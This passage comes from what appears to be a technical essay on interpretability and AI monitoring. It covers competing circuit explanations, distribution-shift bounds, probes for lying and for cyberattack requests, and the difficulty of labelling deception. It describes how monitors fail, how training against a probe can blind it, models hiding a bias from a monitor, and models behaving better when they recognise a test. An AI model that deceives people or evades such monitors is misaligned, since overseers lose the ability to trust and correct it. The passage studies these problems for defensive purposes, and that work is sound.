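Lek and colleagues show that an informative explanation can also score no better than an empty one. If activations point left, right, up or down equally often, the explanation "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the reconstructor's best single guess and its expected squared error stay the same. Their alternative score measures how much an explanation helps to restore a noisy copy of the activation, and "horizontal" does better than an empty explanation on this score. In their tests on Gemma 3 12B, 60.8% of claims were unsupported with this score, compared with 77.8% with the usual one. A better score can exclude some bad explanations, but most of the claims in these tests were still unsupported.

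In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. They imagine an explanation that makes two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model has decided to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the activation, someone could replace the second with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score would depend on how much the new words changed the reconstruction, not on whether they were true.

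Šekrst and Geld prefer interventions, but note that the results of an intervention can also fit several explanations. The state that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited from "rewarded" to "penalised" could have been a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and all three would respond to the same steering.

### How many circuits fit one network?

In a very small network, researchers can list the competing explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is not, or the reverse.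 Méloux and colleagues wanted to know which of these methods the network used, and where.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logical operations, for a total of 45,543. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping internal values had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

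Larger networks had more explanations. When the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had only one. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four tasks. It is hard to guess from these experiments how many explanations a language model would have, because it is far larger but also has far more to learn.

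The counts also include explanations that differ only in small ways. Two circuits count separately even if they use the same algorithm in slightly different places, and a safety team might not care which is right. It would care more if the explanations predicted different behaviour from the network after a change.

#### Later results in language models

Researchers have since found multiple explanations for the same behaviour in language models too. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 on the task of working out whether Mary or John received the milk. After finding one circuit, they searched for another while penalising reuse of the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both solved the task perfectly.

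Removing either circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance, even though nearly all of the other circuit remained. Someone who found only one circuit could easily have concluded that it was the mechanism. Chen and colleagues argue that both circuits operate in the normal model. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that both can do the task, because they tested each circuit with every other connection set to zero, which never happens in ordinary use.

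Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied small groups of neurons in three language models as they answered two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying in the values of 12 neurons from a question about the first step often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group had this effect, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this link with confidence needs a new test.

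#### Do the differences matter?

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that such differences can be harmless. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying sequences of common or rare words. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but each worked about as well on the other kind of word. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests were capable of finding a difference, because they found one in small networks trained to follow two separate rules.

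In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found, less reassuringly, that defensible analyses of GPT-2 small often produced different explanations. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same account of one model. Mahale used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a statement about which layers the behaviour depended on and how many components it involved. Of 15,840 defensible combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement, and two randomly chosen statements differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common attributed it to late layers.

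Much of this disagreement came from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared only the layers named in circuits of the same size, disagreement fell to 27.1%, which is still high for a document that regulators are supposed to rely on.

Mahale also found almost no agreement beyond chance on which examples the circuits got right. This seems to contradict Makou and colleagues, but many of Mahale's circuits were poor explanations. Their accuracy ranged from 51%, about the same as guessing, to 95%, depending on circuit size. The most accurate circuits agreed on 92% of examples, though they rarely made the same mistakes. The study is therefore good evidence that claims about location depend on an analyst's choices, but weaker evidence that equally good circuits behave differently.

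### When one answer is enough

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone with practical aims might not need a unique explanation, as long as the explanation they have predicts the model's behaviour or helps to control it. This is right whenever all the explanations that predict equally well lead to the same answer to the safety question.

The two rotated factors meet that condition for prediction. A linear probe that uses harmfulness and hostility with weights w₁ and w₂ computes

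w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ = ((w₁ − w₂)/√2) u₁ + ((w₁ + w₂)/√2) u₂

A probe on the new factors can therefore make exactly the same predictions. A team that only wants to flag refusals can use either pair of factors, but the choice matters to a team that wants to remove harmfulness without changing tone. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues make a similar distinction between tasks.

| Task | Mixing of concepts that does no harm |
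| --- | --- |
| Sorting cases into two kinds | Any invertible linear mixing |
| Steering | Mixing within a group of related concepts |
| Editing a single piece of knowledge | None, apart from changes of order or scale |

Two steering vectors can be interchangeable for changing a model's behaviour but not for monitoring it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) defines two steering vectors as equivalent if they produce the same outputs for every prompt and steering strength. If later layers use only the first of two activations, adding (1, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 5), so either vector works for steering. But an alarm that measured activations along (1, 5) would respond mostly to the second activation, which has no effect on what the model does.

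The difference between explanations matters more if either of two circuits can produce deceptive answers, and one analyst finds only circuit A while another finds only circuit B. Both explanations may predict the model's current behaviour perfectly and imply that it can deceive its users, but only the first implies that removing A would stop the deception.

The explanations don't have to agree exactly to support a safety claim. If they all predict a refusal rate between 93% and 97% after some change to the model, the team can claim that the rate will be at least 90% without knowing which explanation is right. If one of them predicts 60%, the team needs an experiment that could rule out that explanation.

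This reasoning requires the team to know what is in the equivalence class, and nobody can list every explanation of a large model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues object that success on a practical test supports a wider claim only if explanations that fail at the real goal would also fail the test. A team can still search for explanations that disagree, as Chen and colleagues did by penalising overlap. Mahale proposes that analysts declare all the defensible settings in advance and accept a claim only if enough of them, such as 80%, produce it. The most common claim about GPT-2 was produced by 41.1% of the settings.

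Agreement between analyses can still be misleading if they all share the same flaw. If every harmful request in the team's data is also hostile, many analyses may find the same "harmfulness" concept even though it partly measures tone. Repeating them on the same data would not reveal the mistake, but testing the concept on a few politely worded requests for nerve agents might.

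## What test accuracy says about deployment

The team's 1,000 test requests may include few polite requests for nerve agents, but the chatbot's users may send many. Suppose that the chatbot refuses whenever an internal variable D, its own judgement that a request is harmful, equals 1. The decoder has learned to detect a hostile tone instead. It predicts a refusal whenever this cue, C, equals 1, so its accuracy is how often the cue agrees with what drives the refusals:

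accuracy = P(C = D)

The two agree on 98% of the test requests, because nearly all the harmful requests are hostile and nearly all the harmless ones are polite. In deployment, they agree only half the time, because many harmful requests are polite and many harmless ones are hostile.

| | Test requests | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often the cue agrees with the driver | 98% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a decoder that reads the cue | 98% | 50% |
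| Accuracy of a decoder that reads the driver, with 2% random errors | 98% | 98% |

Both decoders have the same test score. A larger test set from the same source would only make that score more precise. With 1,000 requests, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.9 percentage points either side of 98%, and with 100,000 it is about 0.09. The first decoder would still be right only half the time in deployment.

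The cue and the driver disagree in all 20 of the first decoder's errors. The team would notice this clue only if someone suspected tone and sorted the errors by it. If the cue and the driver had agreed on every test request, the decoder would have made no errors to sort.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a real case of this kind. In a simple game, a language model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true bit from the answer the model is supposed to give, because the two are always the same. In one version of the game, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B were both 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUC of 0.986 and the other 0.080, so the second ranked most cases in the wrong order.

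Training probes on both kinds of conversation fixed the problem in the main experiments, but those probes had about twice as many examples, including correctly labelled conversations with rivals. A team that doesn't foresee a shift won't have such examples.

### A bound on the error in deployment

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on how often a classifier can be wrong when its inputs come from a new source. Apart from a term for sampling error, the limit is

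ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the decoder, S is the source of the test requests and T is deployment. The decoder's error rates in the two settings are ε_S(h) and ε_T(h). The other terms depend on H, the set of decoders that training could have produced, such as all linear probes on one layer:

d(S, T) = 2 · max |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|, over all pairs h and h′ in H

λ = min [ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*)], over all h\* in H

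The divergence d is large if two of these decoders nearly always agree on the test requests but often disagree in deployment, or the reverse. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error any one of them achieves across both settings.

To prove the bound, let h\* be that best decoder. Whenever h is wrong in deployment, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree. They disagree at most ½ d more often in deployment than in the test. Whenever they disagree in the test, one of them must be wrong. Adding these limits gives the bound.

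For the cue example, let H contain only two decoders, one that reads the cue and one that reads the driver without error. The first is wrong on 2% of test requests. The two disagree on 2% of test requests and 50% of deployment requests, so half the divergence is 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48. The second makes no errors in either setting, so λ is 0. The bound is 0.02 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.50, which equals the first decoder's error rate in deployment.

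The team can measure the first term on its labelled test requests. To estimate the divergence, it needs activations from deployment but doesn't need to know what the chatbot did. It can train a classifier to tell test requests from deployment requests, and the better the classifier separates them, the larger the divergence. In the example, the best such classifier checks whether the cue and the driver disagree. They disagree in 50% of deployment requests and 2% of test requests, so the difference is again 0.48.

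But λ includes an error rate in deployment, so the team can't estimate it without labelled deployment cases. Suppose the company has updated the chatbot since the test, and it now refuses half of all requests at random. The activations at the decoder's layer could look exactly as they did before. Yet every decoder would be wrong half the time in deployment, λ would be 0.5, and the bound for the first decoder would be 1.00, which guarantees nothing.

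Lies and hidden goals are much harder to label than refusals. A team with enough labelled deployment cases to estimate λ can measure the decoder's error on them directly, without the bound.

The sampling term is also a serious problem for large networks. For linear probes on the 4,096 activations that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct computes per token, it is about 1.4 even with a million unlabelled requests from each setting. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the theorem is more useful as a list of what the team would need to know than as a way to calculate a guarantee.

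### Equally accurate, but not equally robust

If training could have produced either of the decoders in the first table, the random seed may determine which one the team gets. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They showed that such models can behave very differently on other data.

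In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. The 50 classifiers correctly classified 75.9% of ordinary test photographs on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

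The drop in average accuracy shows that pixelated photographs are hard for all of these classifiers. The larger spread shows that the training data did not determine how a classifier would handle these images. More robust classifiers existed with the same test accuracy, but the training procedure did not select for them.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports a similar difficulty. Google's team trained each probe design with 100 seeds and kept the probe that did best on a separate validation set. This helped only slightly on the final tests, which used different kinds of prompts, and another seed was often much better than the chosen one.

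D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check specific behaviour that ordinary held-out accuracy doesn't cover, and describe three kinds. The safety team could compare the decoder's accuracy across topics, to see whether a good average hides poor accuracy on some of them. It could test the decoder on requests from a new source, such as requests in another language. Or it could change one feature of a request at a time, such as making the tone of a request for a bread recipe hostile, and see whether the decoder's prediction changes when the chatbot's response doesn't. This last test would quickly expose the decoder that relies on tone.

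### When a causal finding carries over

Intervention results can also fail to hold in deployment. Suppose that steering towards harmfulness raises the refusal rate by 40 percentage points for plain requests but only 10 points for requests disguised as fiction. The average effect is 37 points in a test where 90% of requests are plain, but only 25 points in deployment if half of the requests are disguised as fiction.

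Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call the general problem transportability. They ask when researchers may apply a causal effect from an experiment to a new population in which they can only observe. If the two settings differ only in their mix of requests, the answer is

P\*(Y given do(h)) = Σ_z P(Y given do(h), z) · P\*(z)

Here z is the kind of request, and the asterisk marks probabilities in deployment. The effect for each kind comes from the team's experiments, and each kind's share of requests comes from deployment logs. The formula gives 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 points without any new steering experiment.

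Reweighting like this is not always correct. Suppose the requests are the same in both settings, but new software labels more of them as fiction. The average effect is still 37 points, so reweighting by the new labels would introduce an error. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives diagrams of three situations, in which two populations differ in their ages, in how a measured variable depends on age, or in how that variable responds to the treatment. Each situation requires different reasoning, although the data may look alike.

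Pearl and Bareinboim use selection diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark which variables may work differently in the new setting. An effect is transportable if every causal model that fits the diagram and the available data implies the same effect in the new setting. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) describes a procedure for deciding this for any such diagram.

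*External Validity* criticises most writing on the subject for listing threats to a conclusion instead of the assumptions that would justify it. Threats are safer to cite, since an explicit assumption invites criticism. A safety report that warns of "possible distribution shift" has this weakness. An explicit assumption, such as "within each kind of request, this change affects refusals equally in the test and in deployment", is more useful because someone can try to show that it is false.

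Reweighting test results to predict behaviour in deployment is easier to justify for a chatbot than for a medical treatment. As long as the company keeps the same model weights and settings, the chatbot responds to a given input in deployment exactly as it did in testing, apart from random choices. The main difference is in the inputs. Reweighting multiplies the effect measured for each kind of request by that kind's share of requests in deployment, so it can't account for a kind that the team never tested.

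### What robustness would prove

The arguments so far show that good test accuracy may not hold after a shift. Conversely, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system that performs well under a rich enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever produces its data.

Their theorem is about agents, which choose decisions to get a high expected score. A decoder qualifies if it predicts "refuse" or "answer" and scores a point when it is right. The agent's regret δ is how far its expected score falls below the best possible one:

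δ = E[best score] − E[agent's score]

The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting a concept to 0 or reversing a yes/no value. A mixture picks one of several interventions at random, with fixed probabilities. For almost all tasks that meet the theorem's assumptions, if an agent has zero regret under every mixture, its decisions are enough to work out the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its score. If the regret is small but not zero, the recovered model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ while δ is small, and it may leave out weak causal links.

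The two imaginary chatbots show how decisions can reveal causes. Chatbot A's refusals follow the cue, while chatbot B's follow the concept h. Suppose that an engineer will make the chatbot answer with probability q, and will otherwise force h to 1. A decoder knows this plan but can't see the request. If r is the refusal rate when h is forced to 1, the chatbot refuses with probability (1 − q)r, and the best decoder predicts a refusal only while this is above one half. For chatbot B, r is 0.92, so the decoder switches its prediction when q reaches about 0.46. For chatbot A, r is 0.5, so the decoder has no reason to predict a refusal at any q above 0. An observer who finds the switching point can calculate

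r = 1 / (2(1 − q))

This is the effect of an intervention, and the observer has learned it only from the decoder's predictions.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its score. This holds for a decoder that only makes predictions, but not for an alarm that interrupts the chatbot.
- Some shift changes which decision is best.
- The variables include every common cause, though the agent needn't observe them all.
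- Each variable has a limited number of possible values.
- The agent does well after interventions on all of the variables, and after all mixtures of those interventions.

Judging by its title, a later paper listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the result to tasks where decisions do affect the outcome. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Ordinary held-out accuracy covers only the case with no intervention. For the theorem to apply to the team's decoder, someone would have to change the tone, the topic, the harmfulness concept and everything else that influences refusals, separately and in mixtures, and check that the decoder still predicts almost as well as possible. For example, it would have to predict refusals correctly when an engineer forces the harmfulness concept to 0 but leaves the request unchanged, and a decoder that only reads the concept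 fails this test on chatbot A.

Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires "understanding", in the sense of having learned a causal model. This supports Huang and colleagues' claim that competence implies understanding, but only for competence under a very wide range of interventions. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge. Even a perfectly robust decoder might express that knowledge only in its predictions, so its written explanations would need to be checked separately.

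### How probes have fared under shift

Researchers have tested probes for lying on several kinds of distribution shift. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on true statements that followed instructions to be either honest or dishonest, then tested them on deception in quite different scenarios. The AUC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, and they reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive answers caught fell to 73.2%, which is still a considerable success for probes trained on such simple data.

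Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, then compared two ways of getting a model to lie. The first was a prompt that told or pressured the model to answer trivia questions falsely. The second was training, in which 13 models learned to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

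| Detector | Prompted lying | Trained lying | AUC on trained lying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first probe's accuracy on trained lying was close to chance, but its AUC was 0.75, so its scores still carried some information about lying. Much of the failure came from a threshold that no longer separated lies from honest answers. A probe's threshold may therefore need checking in a new setting, even if the probe still ranks cases as well as before.

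Training wasn't the only cause of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues prompted models to behave like those with the gender secret, the first probe again did poorly, so it was bad at detecting this kind of lie in general. The second scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its later drop. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to work better on prompted lies as the models became more capable.

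Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of prompted and trained lies by Kretschmar and colleagues, had already found that lie detectors' balanced accuracy was near chance in many settings. But it is hard to be sure that a model trained to say something false believes otherwise. One of the Liars' Bench models was supposed to believe that its user was male, yet it acted on that belief in only 49% of the cases Cooney and colleagues checked. If a model doesn't hold the belief, its denial isn't a lie, and a detector that classifies it as honest is right. Some of the poor results may therefore be due to wrong labels.

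#### Cues that lie detectors learn

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the cues behind such failures. They had three language models answer factual questions, first as a normal assistant and then as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the normal assistant says. This definition is open to dispute for role-play, but it suits a monitor that is meant to catch false information.

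In the first test, each answer came after the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could do well just by detecting the character's prompt. In the second, true and false answers both came after the character's prompt. The third test separated truth from obedience. One prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to compare "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. The table gives AUC for Llama 3.3 70B.

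| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, with truth and obedience separated | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

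The first four rows are earlier methods, the first two from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. All four scored high with separate prompts, but two fell below chance when the prompt was the same. On the last test, all four usually rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. Telling the truth and following instructions had presumably gone together in most of their training data, much as hostility and harm did in the team's requests.

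Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row partly on questions where the system prompt told the model to answer wrongly. They designed this training data to separate truth from obedience, so the probe's perfect score on the third test is unsurprising. The 0.976 is more impressive, since the characters did not appear in training. So a simple linear probe can be robust to a known cue if its training data breaks the link between that cue and the truth.

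Unknown cues are harder to deal with. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three of the researchers' tests for specific cues, but its AUC with the same prompt was 0.171. The probe was probably relying on a cue that nobody had identified.

#### Readable concepts and better training sets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary probes on raw activations generally did better on shifted test data than probes built from the interpretable concepts of a sparse autoencoder. They shifted the test data for eight of their 113 tasks, for example by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

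The concept labels helped explain some of the failures. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight concepts, including one about materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the concept that another model ranked most relevant raised the AUC on translated text by 0.024. The same procedure raised the AUC by 0.052 on a task about logical relations. On a third task, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight concepts. A readable bottleneck can therefore help someone spot a bad cue, but it doesn't prevent a probe from learning one.

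A change that improves a probe's score on the original test can make the probe worse on other data. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam emails from one to ten examples of spam. Adding many ordinary emails raised the share of spam caught, at a 1% false alarm rate, by 9.3 percentage points. On text messages, the same change lowered the share of spam caught by 3.1 points.

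#### Monitors for harmful requests

Google built probes to detect when users ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. They predict what kind of request the user has made, not how Gemini will respond. The team trained most of them on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
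| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| New design, trained only on short prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed almost every attack in long prompts, a failure that a test on short prompts could not have revealed. The probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so a short harmful passage barely changes the score of a very long prompt. The new design instead uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. This solved most of the problem without training on long prompts, which had made training 22 times as expensive.

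The team could design this fix because it knew what kind of shift to expect. The same probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had disguised, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. Google still found the probes good enough to use in production. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model monitor. When the team sent the 8% of cases with the least certain probe results to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors on average than either did alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

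Other monitors have held up better. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that detect whether an AI agent has read text containing hidden instructions from an attacker. Probes trained only on English worked well on Chinese, and vice versa. Against attacks adapted to defeat them, the probes had AUCs between 0.956 and 1.000 without retraining. Larger training sets improved their performance on data from other sources. Activation oracles have also had some success on tasks unlike those they were trained on.

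Probe accuracy varies so much across these results that a team can't infer a probe's accuracy in one new setting from its accuracy in another. The results don't show that probes generally fail under distribution shift, though. The most useful evidence comes from labelled cases that resemble the intended use and from tests that separate the behaviour from cues the probe might rely on instead.

### When using the tool causes the shift

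Sometimes the cases change because people have started to use the tool. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. In deployment, the classifier would help doctors make that judgement, so the marks wouldn't be there yet.

Selecting models with a decoder has a similar effect. Suppose a company builds 100 versions of a chatbot, of which 20 are unsafe. Its decoder flags 18 of the unsafe versions and 4 of the safe ones, and the company discards the flagged versions.

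| | All versions | Versions the company keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 80 | 76 |
| Unsafe | 20 | 2 |
| Decoder's accuracy | 94% | 97% |
| Share of unsafe versions that the decoder flags | 90% | 0% |

The selection was worthwhile because it cut the share of unsafe versions from 20% to 2.6%. But if the company runs the same decoder again on the remaining versions, it will miss both unsafe ones, even though the decoder's accuracy has risen, so the company needs a different test to find them.

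Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. Suppose the training process makes every version unsafe, and the decoder has an independent 10% chance of missing each one. If the company retrains until a version passes, there is a 65% chance that one of the first ten will. A safety report should therefore state how many versions failed before one passed.

Training a model against a decoder's readings creates a harder problem. If training penalises the model whenever the decoder predicts bad behaviour, the penalty can fall because the behaviour becomes rarer or because the decoder stops recognising it, and the team can't tell which from the readings alone. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, such training may increase λ, the term the team can't estimate without labels, by changing the relation between activations and behaviour.

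Training can have this effect even when it doesn't use the decoder. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which reinforcement learning never used the probe's readings. Afterwards, the probe's average AUC on other kinds of data was 0.376 across four models. An accuracy figure from before a round of training may therefore not apply afterwards. The low score doesn't prove that the models had learned to hide the truth, since the game with allies and rivals also produced scores below 0.5 while the true bit remained easy to decode.

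If an alarm stops the chatbot from replying to flagged requests, nobody sees what the chatbot would have done or can tell which alarms were false. The team can find out by running the same requests in isolation, where no user receives the reply. It can also hold back some labelled cases and at least one other detector from training and selection.

There is still little evidence about how well lie detectors work against deliberate attempts to evade them. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their models against the detectors. They consider such training an important next step, and suggest exercises in which one group builds models that lie and another tries to identify the lies without too many false alarms.

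## Which safety claims prediction can support

How useful a decoder's accuracy is to the safety team depends on what the team wants to claim. The table lists five possible uses of a decoder and the main evidence each one needs.

| What the team claims | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| This conversation needs a person's attention | Hit and false alarm rates on realistic cases, and how common the behaviour is |
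| The behaviour is more common in one condition than in another | Reason to think that the decoder makes errors at the same rates in both conditions |
| This is why the behaviour occurred | A test of the explanation that doesn't rely on the decoder |
| The model doesn't have a dangerous trait | Very few misses on many varied cases where the trait is present |
| The model will behave in a certain way after a change | Correct forecasts about earlier changes of the same kind |

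### Raising an alarm

Sending a conversation to a reviewer is an umbrella decision, so an alarm can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. But the team does need to know how many of its alarms will be right. If a behaviour occurs in a share π of conversations, and the alarm has a hit rate s and a false alarm rate f, then

P(behaviour given alarm) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a million conversations contain 100 real cases. A monitor that catches 99% of these and gives false alarms on 1% of the other 999,900 conversations would flag 99 correctly and 9,999 wrongly, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms would be right. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of conversation, 99% of its alarms would be right.

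This monitor could still be worth using, because reviewers would find 99 of the 100 real cases by reading 10,098 conversations instead of a million. But if the company automatically blocked every flagged conversation, it would wrongly block 101 for every one it blocked correctly.

For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. The team could also pass the flagged conversations to a second monitor. If that monitor had the same error rates and made its errors independently, 98 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain. Two decoders that read the same activations probably share many of their errors, so a monitor that reads the text may be a better second check.

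Natural language autoencoders are too slow for the first check. They generate about 500 tokens per activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

The false alarm rate is easier to measure than the hit rate, because harmless conversations are plentiful. If the team tested 30,000 of them without a false alarm, it could be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. To measure the hit rate on 300 naturally occurring cases, the team would have to search about 3 million conversations. It will probably construct most of its test cases instead, and the alarm may do better or worse on real ones.

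#### Labelling deception

The team can check an alarm for refusals against what the chatbot did. An alarm for deception is harder to check, because the team needs examples in which it knows that a model was trying to mislead someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, so labelling a case requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals.

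Apparent deception may be only a reflex or a learned habit. A stick insect fools predators without intending to, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that learned to write more critical summaries of loan applicants of certain nationalities. This got past a monitor that penalised explicit mentions of nationality. The model may have been hiding its bias on purpose, but a learned habit of harsher wording would have produced the same summaries.

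The model may also be playing a role. In one prompt from MASK, a set of honesty tests, the model is a secret service agent and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue. The reply would count as dishonest under MASK's rules, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scene was real. When they asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers.

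A prompt may change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, the answer "I am Qwen" was honest.

Wrong labels can make a bad detector look better than a good one. Suppose a test labels 100 transcripts as deceptive, but 40 of them are really role-play, and all 100 have dramatic prompts. A perfect deception detector flags only the 60 deceptive transcripts, for a hit rate of 60%, while a detector that only recognises dramatic prompts flags all 100, for a hit rate of 100%.

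Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem and expect each to help only partly. Researchers could look for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its intentions, but they would still have to find out what it believes. They could also take their labels from the reasoning that many models write out before answering. This is sound for current models, but in every example labelled as deceptive, the model would have stated its plan openly. A test using these examples can't show whether a detector would catch a model that kept its plan out of the text.

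A detector trained on role-play may well recognise strategic deception, but researchers need some clear cases of it to find out. Smith and colleagues suggest putting a model in closely related situations that should change its beliefs, and measuring how its actions change.

### Comparing two conditions

Even when its error rates are unknown, a decoder can sometimes show that a behaviour is more common in one condition than in another. If a share p of transcripts contain the behaviour, the decoder flags a share

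r = sp + f(1 − p)

As before, s is the hit rate and f is the false alarm rate. If both are the same in the two conditions, the readings differ by

r₁ − r₂ = (s − f)(p₁ − p₂)

The condition with the higher reading then has more of the behaviour, as long as the hit rate s is greater than the false alarm rate f. The size of the true difference remains unknown. For example, with a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a true difference of 20 percentage points would appear as 9.

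#### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made comparisons of this kind during Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 to find out how often the model recognised a test without saying so. This unverbalised evaluation awareness matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users.

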